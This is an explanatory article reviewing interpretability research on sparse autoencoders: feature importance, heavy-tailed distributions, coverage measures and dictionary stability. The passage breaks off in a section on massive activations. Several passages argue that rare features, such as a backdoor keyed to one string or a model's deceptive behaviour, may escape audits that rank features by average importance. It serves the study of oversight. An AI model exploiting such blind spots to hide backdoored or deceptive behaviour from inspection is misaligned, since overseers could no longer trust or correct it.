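# How concentrated is the importance of a model's learned features, and how much does explaining the top ones cover?

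## Features, their importance and what it means to cover a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network works internally. Training a language model such as Claude or GPT-4 adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. Because no programmer wrote the rules the model uses, researchers have to work them out afterwards. A common method since 2023 is to break the network's internal activity into thousands or millions of learned features and explain those. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as Arabic script, the Golden Gate Bridge or a bug in code.

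Nobody can study millions of features by hand. When researchers rank them by their effect on the output, a few usually come out far ahead, so one option is to explain only those. This works only if the rest are unimportant. A dangerous behaviour that a model shows once in ten million words would barely affect any average, and the features behind it could rank anywhere in the list.

### Activations, features and superposition

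A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for the token, called the activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, this vector has 2,304 entries. Single neurons are a poor guide to what a network computes. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

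Directions in the activation space work better. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's upcoming output, that the model represents, usually as a direction. If one direction stands for Arabic script and another for poetry, the activation on a line of Arabic verse contains a good deal of both, added together. The definition of a feature is not fully settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining features as properties that humans can understand, but hesitated because a model may represent something people have no concept for yet. They leaned towards counting any property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, a definition they admit is slightly circular.

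A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 directions at right angles to one another. It has room for vastly more that are almost at right angles, because the number of such directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Superposition is the use of this extra room: the network represents more features than it has dimensions and puts up with some interference between them. Elhage and colleagues showed it happening in a network small enough to check by eye. It squeezes a list of made-up features $x$ into a few dimensions and then tries to recover them:

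$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b), \qquad L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x_i')^2$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the weight $I_i$ sets how heavily the loss counts an error on feature $i$. With five features and two dimensions, the result depends on how often the features are absent. When they are nearly always present, the network represents the two with the highest weights, at right angles, and drops the other three. When each is absent 80% of the time, it represents four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere, and sharing dimensions adds little error.

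Even so, some features may get no direction at all. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same toy network with equal weights and finds a regime in which the network leaves out some features even though the directions of the others already overlap. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports a similar split with 1,000 features of unequal frequency. The network represents each feature either almost fully or hardly at all, and it tends to represent the more frequent ones better. If real models behave this way, a model has fewer features than there are facts in its training text, and the facts left out are mostly the rarest.

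### Sparse autoencoders

Superposition hides the features, since nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to find them. It has two steps. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a strength for each of its units, called latents. The decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ by adding up one fixed direction $d_i$ per latent, each multiplied by that latent's strength:

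$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the latents:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\Big]$$

Here the $d_i$ have length one. The penalty pushes most latents to zero on any token, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. The full set of latents is called the dictionary, and the number of latents is its width. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and kept only the $k$ largest latents on each token. This sets the number of active latents directly and avoids the penalty's side effect of shrinking every active latent towards zero.

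The largest early test on a commercial model came from the AI company Anthropic. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The usual way to report the remainder is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

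$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. A perfect dictionary scores 0, and one that always guesses the mean scores 1. Claude's dictionaries scored at most 0.35.

The autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct activations using few active latents. Its training objective doesn't measure whether a latent is meaningful or affects the model's output. A latent may therefore match a feature of the model, part of one, or nothing the model uses, though many papers call latents "features". Whether a latent matters to the model is a separate question that requires an experiment.

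### Ablation and attribution

Ablation directly tests a latent's importance. A researcher runs the model on a text with one latent set to zero and records how the output changes. When Bricken and colleagues did this with a latent for Arabic script on a short Arabic passage, the model got worse at predicting every token in Arabic script and better at predicting the full stop, which other scripts also use. Some researchers set the latent to its average value instead of zero, which keeps whatever it contributes equally to all texts.

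The trouble is cost. Ablation takes a separate run of the model for every active latent at every position. Attribution estimates the same quantity for all latents at once. Choose a number $m$ that summarises the output, for instance the score of the word "Sacramento" minus the score of "Albany". The gradient $\nabla_x m$ gives the rate at which $m$ changes as the activation moves in each direction. Setting latent $i$ to zero moves the activation by $-f_i(x)\,d_i$, so to a first approximation $m$ falls by

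$$\mathrm{attribution}_i(x) = f_i(x)\,\big(d_i \cdot \nabla_x m\big)$$

In words: the latent's activation, times the gradient along its decoder direction.

Templeton and colleagues illustrated this contrast by asking Claude 3 Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five latents with the largest ablation effect stood for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are the steps a person would take to reach the answer. Sorting latents by how strongly they fired would have missed most of this, because the Lakers latent ranked 70th and the California latent 97th. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest ablation effect, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attribution. They describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts the top latents merely reflected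 the input or the output.

How far attribution can be trusted depends on the method it is checked against. Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 with ablation across their case studies. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) compared attribution on Gemma-2-2B with exact patching, which gives a latent the value it has on another text. The correlation was 0.84 overall and more than 0.95 among the top 5% of latents. It was 0.36 against zero ablation and 0.19 against mean ablation, the latter too weak to distinguish from chance. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) found that attribution underestimates effects in the earliest layers, and switched to averaging the gradient over ten points between a latent's original value and its replacement.

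Attribution can fail on rare, decisive features. Suppose the model is choosing between two words, and a single latent supplies the whole gap of 12 between their scores. The model is then almost certain, so its loss and the gradient of the loss are both almost zero. Attribution on the loss gives the latent an effect of about 0.00007. Ablating the latent makes the two words equally likely and raises the loss to 0.69, more than nine thousand times the attributed effect. Attribution on the difference in scores gives the correct answer of 12, which is a good reason to use score differences, as Templeton and colleagues did.

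### Frequency times effect

Importance, as researchers usually rank it, is an average over many texts. Ablating a latent that is silent changes nothing, so the average splits into two factors:

$$\text{importance} = \text{share of tokens on which the latent fires} \times \text{average effect when it fires}$$

Sarkar and Deka compute such a score for every latent, averaging the absolute values of its effects so that helpful and harmful ones do not cancel.

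A latent can be high on one of the two factors and very low on the other. A latent that fires on 10% of tokens and shifts the loss by 0.01 nats when it does has an importance of 0.001. (A nat is the natural unit of log-probability, and a shift of 0.01 nats changes the probability of the right token by about 1%.) A latent that fires once in ten million tokens and shifts the loss by 5 nats, which changes the probability by a factor of about 150, has an importance of 0.0000005. That is two thousand times less, although this latent determines the output wherever it fires.

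The latent in the example would probably not appear in the measurement at all. Such tests commonly use a sample of 100,000 tokens, in which a latent that rare has a 99% chance of never firing, if firings are independent. Templeton and colleagues declared a latent dead if it did not fire for ten million tokens. That test would declare the latent in the example dead more than a third of the time, and more often if its firings came in clusters, as words on one subject do.

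In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, a feature's importance $I_i$ is the weight the loss gives to errors on that feature. It does not include how often the feature occurs, which is set separately. Jain (2024), in *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, varied the two independently. When the rarest features had the largest weights, no feature got its own dimension, and all the features the network represented were in superposition. This would be worrying in a real model, because the features with the largest weights would also be the hardest to isolate. I would not rely on this result much, because the network had only five features and two dimensions, and with equal weights it dropped the most frequent features, which surprised Jain and conflicts with the larger simulations.

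### Heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed when a few items are far larger than the typical one and very many are small or rare. City sizes and word frequencies are familiar examples. The standard model is a power law, in which the item ranked $i$ has size proportional to $1/i^s$. When $s = 1$, known as Zipf's law, the millionth item is a tenth the size of the hundred-thousandth.

Two summaries say how concentrated such a list is. The share held by the top $k$ is what it sounds like: add up the first $k$ importances and divide by the total. The participation ratio needs no choice of $k$:

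$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i I_i\big)^2}{\sum_i I_i^2}$$

The ratio equals $n$ if $n$ items are equally important and the others have no importance, and it equals 1 if one item holds everything. Because the importances are squared, the ratio depends mostly on the largest items and almost ignores the small ones, so it is a mistake to read it as the number of items that matter. For importances $1/i$ over 1,000 items, the ratio is about 34, but the top 34 items hold only about 55% of the total. With the same formula over a billion items, the ratio is still only 276, and the top 276 items hold 29% of the total. Sarkar and Deka report a ratio of about 280 for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, which is as consistent with a very long tail as with a short one.

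The exponent matters even more than the choice of summary. Suppose a model has a billion features, and a dictionary captures the ten million most common. These figures are loosely based on Claude. About 12 million latents were alive in the largest Claude dictionary, and Chris Olah guessed in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the model has at least a hundred times more features than that. The table shows the results if the most common feature fires on every token and the firing rates of the others follow a power law.

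| Exponent | Share of firings from the ten million commonest | Firings of the remaining 990 million | Participation ratio of the frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 78% | 4.6 per token | 276 |
| 1.2 | 98% | one in 8 tokens | 22 |
| 1.5 | 99.98% | one in 1,760 tokens | 6 |

At an exponent of 1.5, the uncaptured features account for a negligible share of firings, but one of them would still fire every few pages. At an exponent of 1, the model would use several of them on every token.

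The best direct measurement comes from Peter and Søgaard (2025). *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* counted how often latents fired in three dictionaries of about 16,000 to 65,000 latents, trained on an early layer of Gemma-2-2B. In the middle of the range, frequency fell with rank at exponents between 1.00 and 1.20, which is the awkward part of the table. Among the rarest latents, it fell faster than any power law. The tail may be thinner than a power law suggests, or the steeper fall may reflect the limits of the measurement. The count covered only 100,000 tokens, too few to measure latents that fire much less than once in that many tokens, and it counted latents of a small dictionary, not features of the model. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests sparse autoencoders on artificial data, uses Zipf-like frequencies by default and notes that very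 rare features are hard to learn while very common ones dominate the reconstruction loss. That alone could cause a dictionary to lack rare latents.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give a simple argument for why dictionaries represent common features before rarer ones. They consider features that are either present or absent, all of the same strength. Each time a feature occurs, it adds 1 to the loss in reconstruction error if it has no latent, and only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ if it has its own. Adding a latent for feature $i$ thus reduces the average loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, where $p_i$ is the feature's frequency, so an autoencoder with $N$ latents does best by assigning them to the $N$ most common features. This calculation ignores a feature's effect on the output. Michaud and colleagues say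 they do not know the exponent in real models, which Elhage and colleagues had already listed as an open question in 2022.

### Three kinds of coverage

Saying that the explained features "cover" a model means that they account for some share of something, which can be any of three different things.

Coverage of activation variance is the share of the variance in the activations that the explained features reconstruct. For a whole dictionary it is $1 - \mathrm{FVU}$, and for part of a dictionary it is calculated the same way, with only the chosen latents included in the reconstruction. This is easy to compute, but it counts errors in every direction equally, even though some directions affect the model's predictions more than others. Peter and Søgaard found a correlation of about 0.8 between FVU and the damage to the model's predictions, which is high, but a dictionary could still reconstruct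 most of the variance and miss directions that matter for the predictions.

Coverage of average behaviour asks about predictions instead. Researchers replace the activations with the reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and see how much worse it predicts ordinary text. They usually set the result against a floor, the loss when the activations are deleted outright:

$$\text{share of loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{rebuilt}}}{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

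Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% with the 4,096-latent dictionary they studied most, and 94.5% with one of 131,072. They asked readers to treat such numbers with considerable caution, since they expected a long tail in which each further gain requires more and more features. The floor also inflates the score, because deleting the activations damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues report 98.2% by this formula for their 16-million-latent dictionary on GPT-4, but GPT-4 running on the reconstruction predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Both figures describe the dictionary as a whole, including latents that nobody has explained.

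Coverage of high-stakes behaviour is the share of seriously harmful actions that the explained features account for, with each action weighted by its harm rather than its frequency. It has no standard formula, because computing it would require a list of the harmful cases, and the cases people most want to catch are the ones they have not thought of. The other two kinds of coverage reveal little about it. For example, leaving out the latent in the earlier example increases the loss by 0.0000005 nats on average, far below what any test of recovered loss can detect, and the latent's contribution to the variance is just as hard to detect.

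### Concentration or tail

Researchers agree that some of a model's features matter more than others, but they can still disagree about whether explaining the most important ones is enough. The disagreement is about two hypotheses.

The concentration hypothesis is that most of a model's behavior, including dangerous behavior, comes from a modest number of features that the model also uses for ordinary text. The evidence for ordinary behavior is decent. Marks and colleagues found that fewer than 100 nodes, counting both latents and reconstruction errors, explained most of a small model's performance at matching verbs to subjects. A model can also represent a rare concept by combining more common features. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together suffice to pick out New York City. A model might deceive its users with the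 same features it uses to write about deception in novels, which fire often enough for a dictionary to learn them.

The tail hypothesis holds that most features are rare, that dictionaries miss them, and that some of them matter enormously when they fire. Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude can name them all. In the Anthropic note, Olah compares such features to dark matter and suggests that they may be the vast majority, though he adds that they matter less because they are uncommon. Rarity reduces a feature's contribution to average behaviour, but not necessarily its importance for safety. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be able to claim that a model will *never* deliberately deceive, and they saw a complete list of features as a promising route, because such a claim has to cover every feature. A backdoor that responds to one particular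 string would rank near the bottom of any list ordered by average importance.

Both hypotheses predict the same steep curve on ordinary text, so measuring that curve more precisely will not show which is right. They differ on whether a rare dangerous act involves common features in an unusual combination or its own features that rarely fire.

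## How many features matter on ordinary text: a width sweep on Gemma-2-2B

Importance on ordinary text indicates how many latents researchers would have to explain to account for a model's average behaviour, though it can't show where dangerous behaviour comes from. Sarkar and Deka made the most detailed attempt to find that number, by measuring how it changes as the dictionary grows. The number of latents that affect the output might remain a fixed share of the dictionary, in which case every larger dictionary would leave more to explain, or it might level off, which would limit the work.

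### The sweep

The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. Sarkar and Deka used seven of them for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with widths from 16,384 to 1,048,576 and about the same number of active latents per token. They ran the model on 200 passages of up to 512 tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, and gave each latent an average attribution score $a_i$. They measured changes in the output by KL divergence, which is a measure of how far the model's predicted probabilities move. They used only the last token of each passage, so the scores are based on 200 predictions. A latent that affects one prediction in ten thousand has about a 2% chance of affecting any of the 200.

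They set the threshold so that 2% of the latents in the smallest dictionary exceed it, which makes 328 latents "causally active" by definition. They then applied the same threshold to the six larger dictionaries, where the count could vary. The last column of the table gives the values of a curve they fitted to the four largest widths.

| Width | Causally active latents | Share of the dictionary | Fitted curve |
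|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 328 | 2.0% | 37 |
| 32,768 | 240 | 0.73% | 73 |
| 65,536 | 171 | 0.26% | 143 |
| 131,072 | 532 | 0.41% | 275 |
| 262,144 | 488 | 0.19% | 512 |
| 524,288 | 763 | 0.15% | 892 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,427 | 0.14% | 1,385 |

Over the whole range, the number of causally active latents grew 4.35-fold, while the number of latents that fired on more than one token in 10,000 grew 15.6-fold, from 15,973 to 249,566. The other three quarters of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired or fired too rarely to count. The participation ratio stayed near 280 throughout. It would have risen if each strong latent had split into several equal, weaker ones, so the top of the distribution seems fairly stable. The dip at 65,536 is unexplained. Sarkar and Deka suspect feature splitting, but they had not saved the decoder directions needed to test for it properly.

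Two further results suggest that importance is concentrated. In a separate test of three types of dictionary, a 16-fold increase in width raised the count only 1.3- to 1.6-fold. In Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-410m, models from three different developers, the top 2% of latents accounted for most of the total attribution.

### How much of the result holds up

Part of the slow growth follows from the definition of the score, which falls when a latent fires less often. Suppose a latent fires on 1% of tokens, and a larger dictionary divides its work among ten latents that each fire on 0.1%. Each of the ten gets a tenth of the old score, and all ten may miss the threshold, although nothing in the model has changed. In general, the number of latents above a threshold $\varepsilon$ obeys

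$$N(\varepsilon) \le \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sum_i a_i$$

With a fixed number of active latents per token, there is little reason to expect the total on the right to grow with width. If it doesn't grow, the count above a fixed threshold must eventually level off, whatever the model.

The choice of threshold therefore matters, and the results failed the check on it. Sarkar and Deka had committed in advance to a criterion that the count should grow less than tenfold at four or more of five thresholds, but it did so at only three. The count grew 3.1- to 4.4-fold at the original threshold and at three and ten times that value. It grew 12.3-fold at 0.3 times the threshold and 21.4-fold at 0.1 times, which is faster than the number of firing latents grew. They attribute this to noise among the weak scores, but it could equally mean that larger dictionaries mainly add latents with small average effects,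 as the tail hypothesis predicts. An appendix reports a second check, in which the count grew 4.0- to 4.7-fold at thresholds from a quarter to four times the original. This is hard to reconcile with the 12.3-fold growth at 0.3 times, and the paper does not explain the difference.

The result also depends on matching the number of active latents per token. In Gemma Scope's standard dictionaries, the wider ones have more active latents per token, and the number of latents above the threshold rises from 328 to 28,801, an 88-fold increase for a 64-fold increase in width. Sarkar and Deka treat this as a distortion, which is reasonable if the aim is to isolate the effect of width. But anyone explaining the largest standard dictionary would face 28,801 latents above the threshold, not 1,427.

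The weakest claim is that the count levels off. The fitted curve is $N(m) = \kappa\,(1 - e^{-m/\tau})$, where $m$ is the width and the ceiling $\kappa$ is estimated at 1,990. Sarkar and Deka interpret this ceiling as the number of independent directions through which the layer affects the output, out of a possible 2,304. One 95% interval for the ceiling runs from 0 to 4,225 and another from 545 to 5,130. Both include values that make no sense because they are below the 1,427 already counted or above the layer's 2,304 dimensions. Sarkar and Deka recommend relying on the ratio of the ceiling to the number of dimensions, which is 0.77 to 0.86 depending on the curve, but dividing by a constant does not make an estimate more certain. The curve also assumes the levelling-off it is supposed to demonstrate, and the seven counts do not show a ceiling. In the last doubling of width, the count rose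 1.87-fold, nearly in proportion, compared with 1.55-fold on the fitted curve.

The paper also reports that the count does not change with model size, because Gemma-2-9B also has 328 causally active latents. The counts match automatically because each model's threshold is set so that 2% of its 16,384 latents pass, which is 328. A better test applied the larger model's threshold to the smaller model's scores and got 336. But that threshold is more than twelve times the one in the width sweep, and a higher threshold cannot produce a higher count. The scores in this comparison must therefore be on a different scale from those in the sweep, and the paper does not make clear why. The comparison also covers only one width of the 9B model's dictionaries.

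Attribution is less of a concern than its weak correlation with zero ablation suggests. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) reports better results for it on the same model, using tasks with a known answer, such as naming a country's capital, and computing attribution separately for each prompt. Among ablations that had any effect, attribution correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91% of cases, compared with 22% for a linear probe, which predicts the effect from correlations between activations and outputs. But predicting the sign of an effect is easier than ranking thousands of latents by size, and generic text has no single answer to measure against.

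A latent can score high without matching a real feature. Sarkar and Deka tested this on a toy model with 64 dimensions and 500 features, of which 50 affected the output. They trained 24 dictionaries and checked whether the high-scoring latents pointed along any of the 50 true directions. None did, even when a cosine similarity of 0.3 counted as a match (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). This may be because of the dictionaries they trained, since other dictionaries have recovered true directions. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) used a smaller toy model that represented 22 features, and the best dictionaries found all 22 at a similarity of at least 0.9. But some matching latents had no effect when their feature was present, because they never fired. This happened with 2 of the 22 in a well-trained dictionary and 17 in a poor one.

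A control on Gemma-2-2B raises the same doubt. When Sarkar and Deka replaced the trained decoder directions with random ones, the count fell only from 328 to 225. When they replaced the encoder with a random one, nearly every latent fired and the count rose to 3,040. The count evidently depends much more on how many latents fire than on whether their directions match anything the model has learned.

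The sweep still supports a narrower finding about average behaviour. When dictionaries have equally many active latents per token, a few hundred latents dominate the attribution at this layer, and this changes little when the dictionary is made 64 times wider. The number of weaker latents keeps growing, and nothing in the sweep suggests that this growth stops. The dominant latents are also not especially easy to explain. A small language model rated the coherence of the top 20 latents and of 20 controls on a five-point scale, and the top 20 scored 0.15 points lower.

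### What generic text misses

A latent can be unimportant on average but essential to one task. Sarkar and Deka tested for this with a known circuit in Pythia-70m, a very small language model. Marks and colleagues had used attribution to identify the latents that match verbs to their subjects, and 56 of these are in layer 4. Sarkar and Deka checked whether a ranking of all 32,768 latents in that layer's dictionary would place the 56 near the top.

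When the ranking came from prompts for the grammar task, it largely did:

| Latents included | Number of latents | Circuit latents recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 328 | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Top 2% | 656 | 43 of 56 (77%) |
| Top 5% | 1,639 | 55 of 56 (98%) |

The 98% is weaker evidence than it looks because at least 92% of the latents scored zero on these prompts, leaving at most about 2,600 with nonzero scores. If the circuit's latents are among those, picking 1,639 of them at random would recover at least 63% of the circuit on average. The top 1% is a more demanding test. It included 24 of the circuit's 56 latents, while a random choice of the same size from that pool would include 7 to 11 on average. Some of the agreement also comes from using attribution both to select the circuit and to rank the latents.

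When the ranking came from generic text, recall fell to 4%, or about two of the 56 latents. A random 5% of the dictionary would have done as well. This result fits better with Sarkar and Deka's description of a core of latents that many tasks share, surrounded by latents specific to each task, than with their description of the causally active latents on generic text as the union of many task-specific circuits. That union would have to contain this circuit, but the latents found on generic text do not.

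Someone who explained the top 5% of latents on generic text would still have missed nearly every latent this layer uses to match verbs to subjects, which is an ordinary part of English. A larger sample of text would probably help with grammar, since the relevant sentences are common, but it would not help with a behaviour that appears once in ten million words. Ranking by importance can find the latents behind such a behaviour, but only on prompts that trigger it, and choosing those prompts requires knowing what to look for. The test covers one task and one layer of a tiny model, so the 4% may not carry over to larger models. The reason for the drop should carry over, because an average over texts gives little weight to anything that few of the texts involve.

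A few latents can matter a great deal within a single task. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) selected latents for several tasks that a model has to learn from examples in its prompt, and ablated them together. On one task, removing nine latents cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine others that fired about as often and as strongly left it at 93.6%, so firing rate alone doesn't explain the difference. Removing the selected latents reduced accuracy in all twelve combinations of task and dictionary type, by between 4 and 82 percentage points. Some of the same latents recurred across tasks, as they would have to if importance is concentrated in a few latents overall. But if most tasks also have latents of their own, the total number that matter could still be very large.

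### Firing rate and effect

Latents that fire rarely can still have causal effects, so ignoring them is risky. Sarkar and Deka compared how often each latent fired with whether it counted as causally active, using 20 dictionaries of four types. They had predicted a strong positive correlation, above 0.70, but the overall correlation was 0.24. In three of the four types it was negative, between −0.10 and −0.70, so latents in those types that fired rarely were *more* likely to be causally active.

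The exception was the TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents on each token and showed a correlation of +0.74. Sarkar and Deka explain this by the selection rule. A latent fires only if it is among the strongest on a token, so latents that fire often also tend to have high activations, which enter the attribution score directly.

The negative correlations are striking because the score already penalises rarity, so the rarer latents in these dictionaries must often have had much larger effects when they fired. However, the correlations vary widely, and −0.10 is close to zero. These latents are also only relatively rare, since every latent that passed the threshold had fired often enough to register in a small sample. The result is a reason not to discard rare latents, but it gives no evidence about latents that fire once in ten million tokens.

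Other work confirms that the effect per firing varies greatly. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, picked latents in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B whose decoder directions favour a coherent group of output words, such as *frozen*, *ice* and *chilled*. They paired each with another latent that fired at the same position and had a decoder direction of the same length. Ablating the first kind changed the score of its main word by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the second kind. Measuring word scores favours the first kind, since a latent can also act through attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. In a separate experiment, latents that looked specialised for attention changed it more than their matched controls did, by a median ratio of at least nine.

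Rare firing also makes effects harder to estimate. Guo and colleagues show that the average attribution of an ablation has two parts. Writing $f$ for the latent's activation and $g$ for the gradient along its direction, and leaving out the sign,

$$\mathbb{E}[f g] = \mathbb{E}[f]\,\mathbb{E}[g] + \mathrm{cov}(f, g)$$

The first term uses the gradient averaged over all texts, but a rare latent fires on almost none of them. The covariance can then be the larger term, and it can have either sign, so an estimate from averages alone may get the sign of a rare latent's effect wrong. Computing the product on each text before averaging avoids this error, but it requires texts on which the latent fires.

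### Whether the shape is a power law

Several works describe these distributions as power laws. If they are, an exponent measured on common latents would also predict how many rare ones there are, because a power law has the same form at every scale. A heavy tail alone is not enough to make this prediction.

Gao and colleagues described a different shape in 2024. They counted firings over 15 million tokens and found that the logarithm of a latent's firing rate was approximately Gaussian, which makes the rate itself lognormal. They also plotted each latent's average squared activation, which they called its importance. This approximates how much the latent contributes to the reconstruction, not how much it affects the model's output. The logarithm of importance looked "a bit more like" a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. If it were exactly Laplace,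 importance would follow a power law at both its high and low ends. So a power law may fit the squared activations better than the firing rates.

A power law and a lognormal are easy to confuse. On a plot of size against rank with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line, while a lognormal gets steadily steeper towards the rare end but can look straight in the middle. Peter and Søgaard found a curve like this and called it a power law. For squared activations they report exponents between 1.03 and 1.27, with the straight line accounting for 74% to 86% of the variation. This is a weak test, because any sorted list goes steadily down.

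The exponent also varies between dictionaries. Michaud and colleagues measured firing rates in two Gemma Scope dictionaries, between the 100th and the 10,000th most frequent latent. The exponent was 0.74 for the dictionary with about 16,000 latents and 0.57 for the one with about 32,000, compared with 1.00 to 1.20 in Peter and Søgaard's dictionaries. These differences greatly change any extrapolation. In the earlier example of a billion features and a dictionary of the ten million most common, the dictionary would account for 78% of all firings with an exponent of 1, 30% with 0.74, and 14% with 0.57. Michaud and colleagues do not trust the extrapolation, because they question whether the true distribution is a power law and whether latents fire as often as the features they represent.

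Other evidence for the name is weaker. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gave each latent a quota of tokens on which it could fire. Quotas that followed Zipf's law recovered over 10% more of the model's loss than equal quotas did. This shows that features occur at unequal rates, but a lognormal distribution would also explain that.

In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) applied the term to ablation effects in a model that forecasts time series such as electricity data. He ablated 64 of the 8,192 latents in each of three layers and measured the increase in forecast error. The largest increase was 27.7 times the median in an early layer and 30.5 times in a middle layer, but only 3.9 times in the last. When he repeated the last layer with 200 latents and more data, the ratio fell to 1.03, so every latent seemed equally important. Each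 ablation there raised the error by about 2.37, yet removing all 200 latents together left it unchanged. The 2.37 probably comes mostly from replacing the activation with an imperfect reconstruction, which happens each time a single latent is ablated, rather than from losing the latent. The same replacement may distort the ratios in the other two layers. Mishra also chose the 64 latents with the longest decoder directions rather than a random sample, and he did not fit a power law to them.

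"Heavy-tailed" is a safer description than "power law". Justifying "power law" would require measuring effects on the output over several orders of magnitude and showing that a power law fits them better than a lognormal. None of these works does that. The two shapes also differ most at the rare end, where a sample of text contains the fewest firings.

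## Top-ranked features that change when the dictionary is retrained

Researchers usually rank latents by importance within a single training run. Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random weights set by a seed, and a different seed produces a different dictionary for the same model and text. If the top latents differ between runs, an explanation of them reflects the choice of seed as much as it reflects the model.

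### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. They paired the latents to maximize average similarity, and counted a pair as shared if the encoder directions and the decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Of the 32,768 latents, 42% were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,072 latents, 30% were shared. When they trained nine dictionaries on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, so a single run misses interpretable features that another would find. Training a larger dictionary is the usual remedy for missing features,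 but larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their latents.

A larger experiment was more reassuring. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2. About 52% of latents were stable (they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs), and about 10% were unstable (they reappeared in at most 5%). Deleting random groups of stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents fired less often (on 0.18% of tokens, versus 0.44%) and mostly responded to spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor".

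An unstable latent can still reflect something real. Two runs may describe the same plane with different pairs of axes, so their individual latents differ even though the plane is the same. Gerasimov and colleagues showed this in artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to a plane. The ordinary features recurred almost every time, but those in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable latents of one run also span roughly the same space as those of another. This is weaker evidence, because that space has an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's 768, and two spaces that large overlap a good deal by chance.

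### Massive activations

These results describe typical latents. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that the most important ones behave differently because of a peculiarity of the language models themselves.

A massive activation is an entry of an activation vector that is larger than 100 and roughly a thousand or more times the median entry. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed this definition and found such entries in many models. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest is 2,622, the median is 0.2, and at most four of the roughly 40,000 entries for a short sentence qualify. Massive activations occur on the first token and, in some models, on punctuation or words like "and". Their values hardly depend on the text. Setting the four to zero cut LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%, but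 setting them to their average values changed almost nothing, so the model evidently uses them as constants. They draw attention to their tokens, which lets an attention head that has nothing useful to retrieve do almost nothing. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), once massive activations appear, the first token's activation vector points in nearly the same direction whatever the text.

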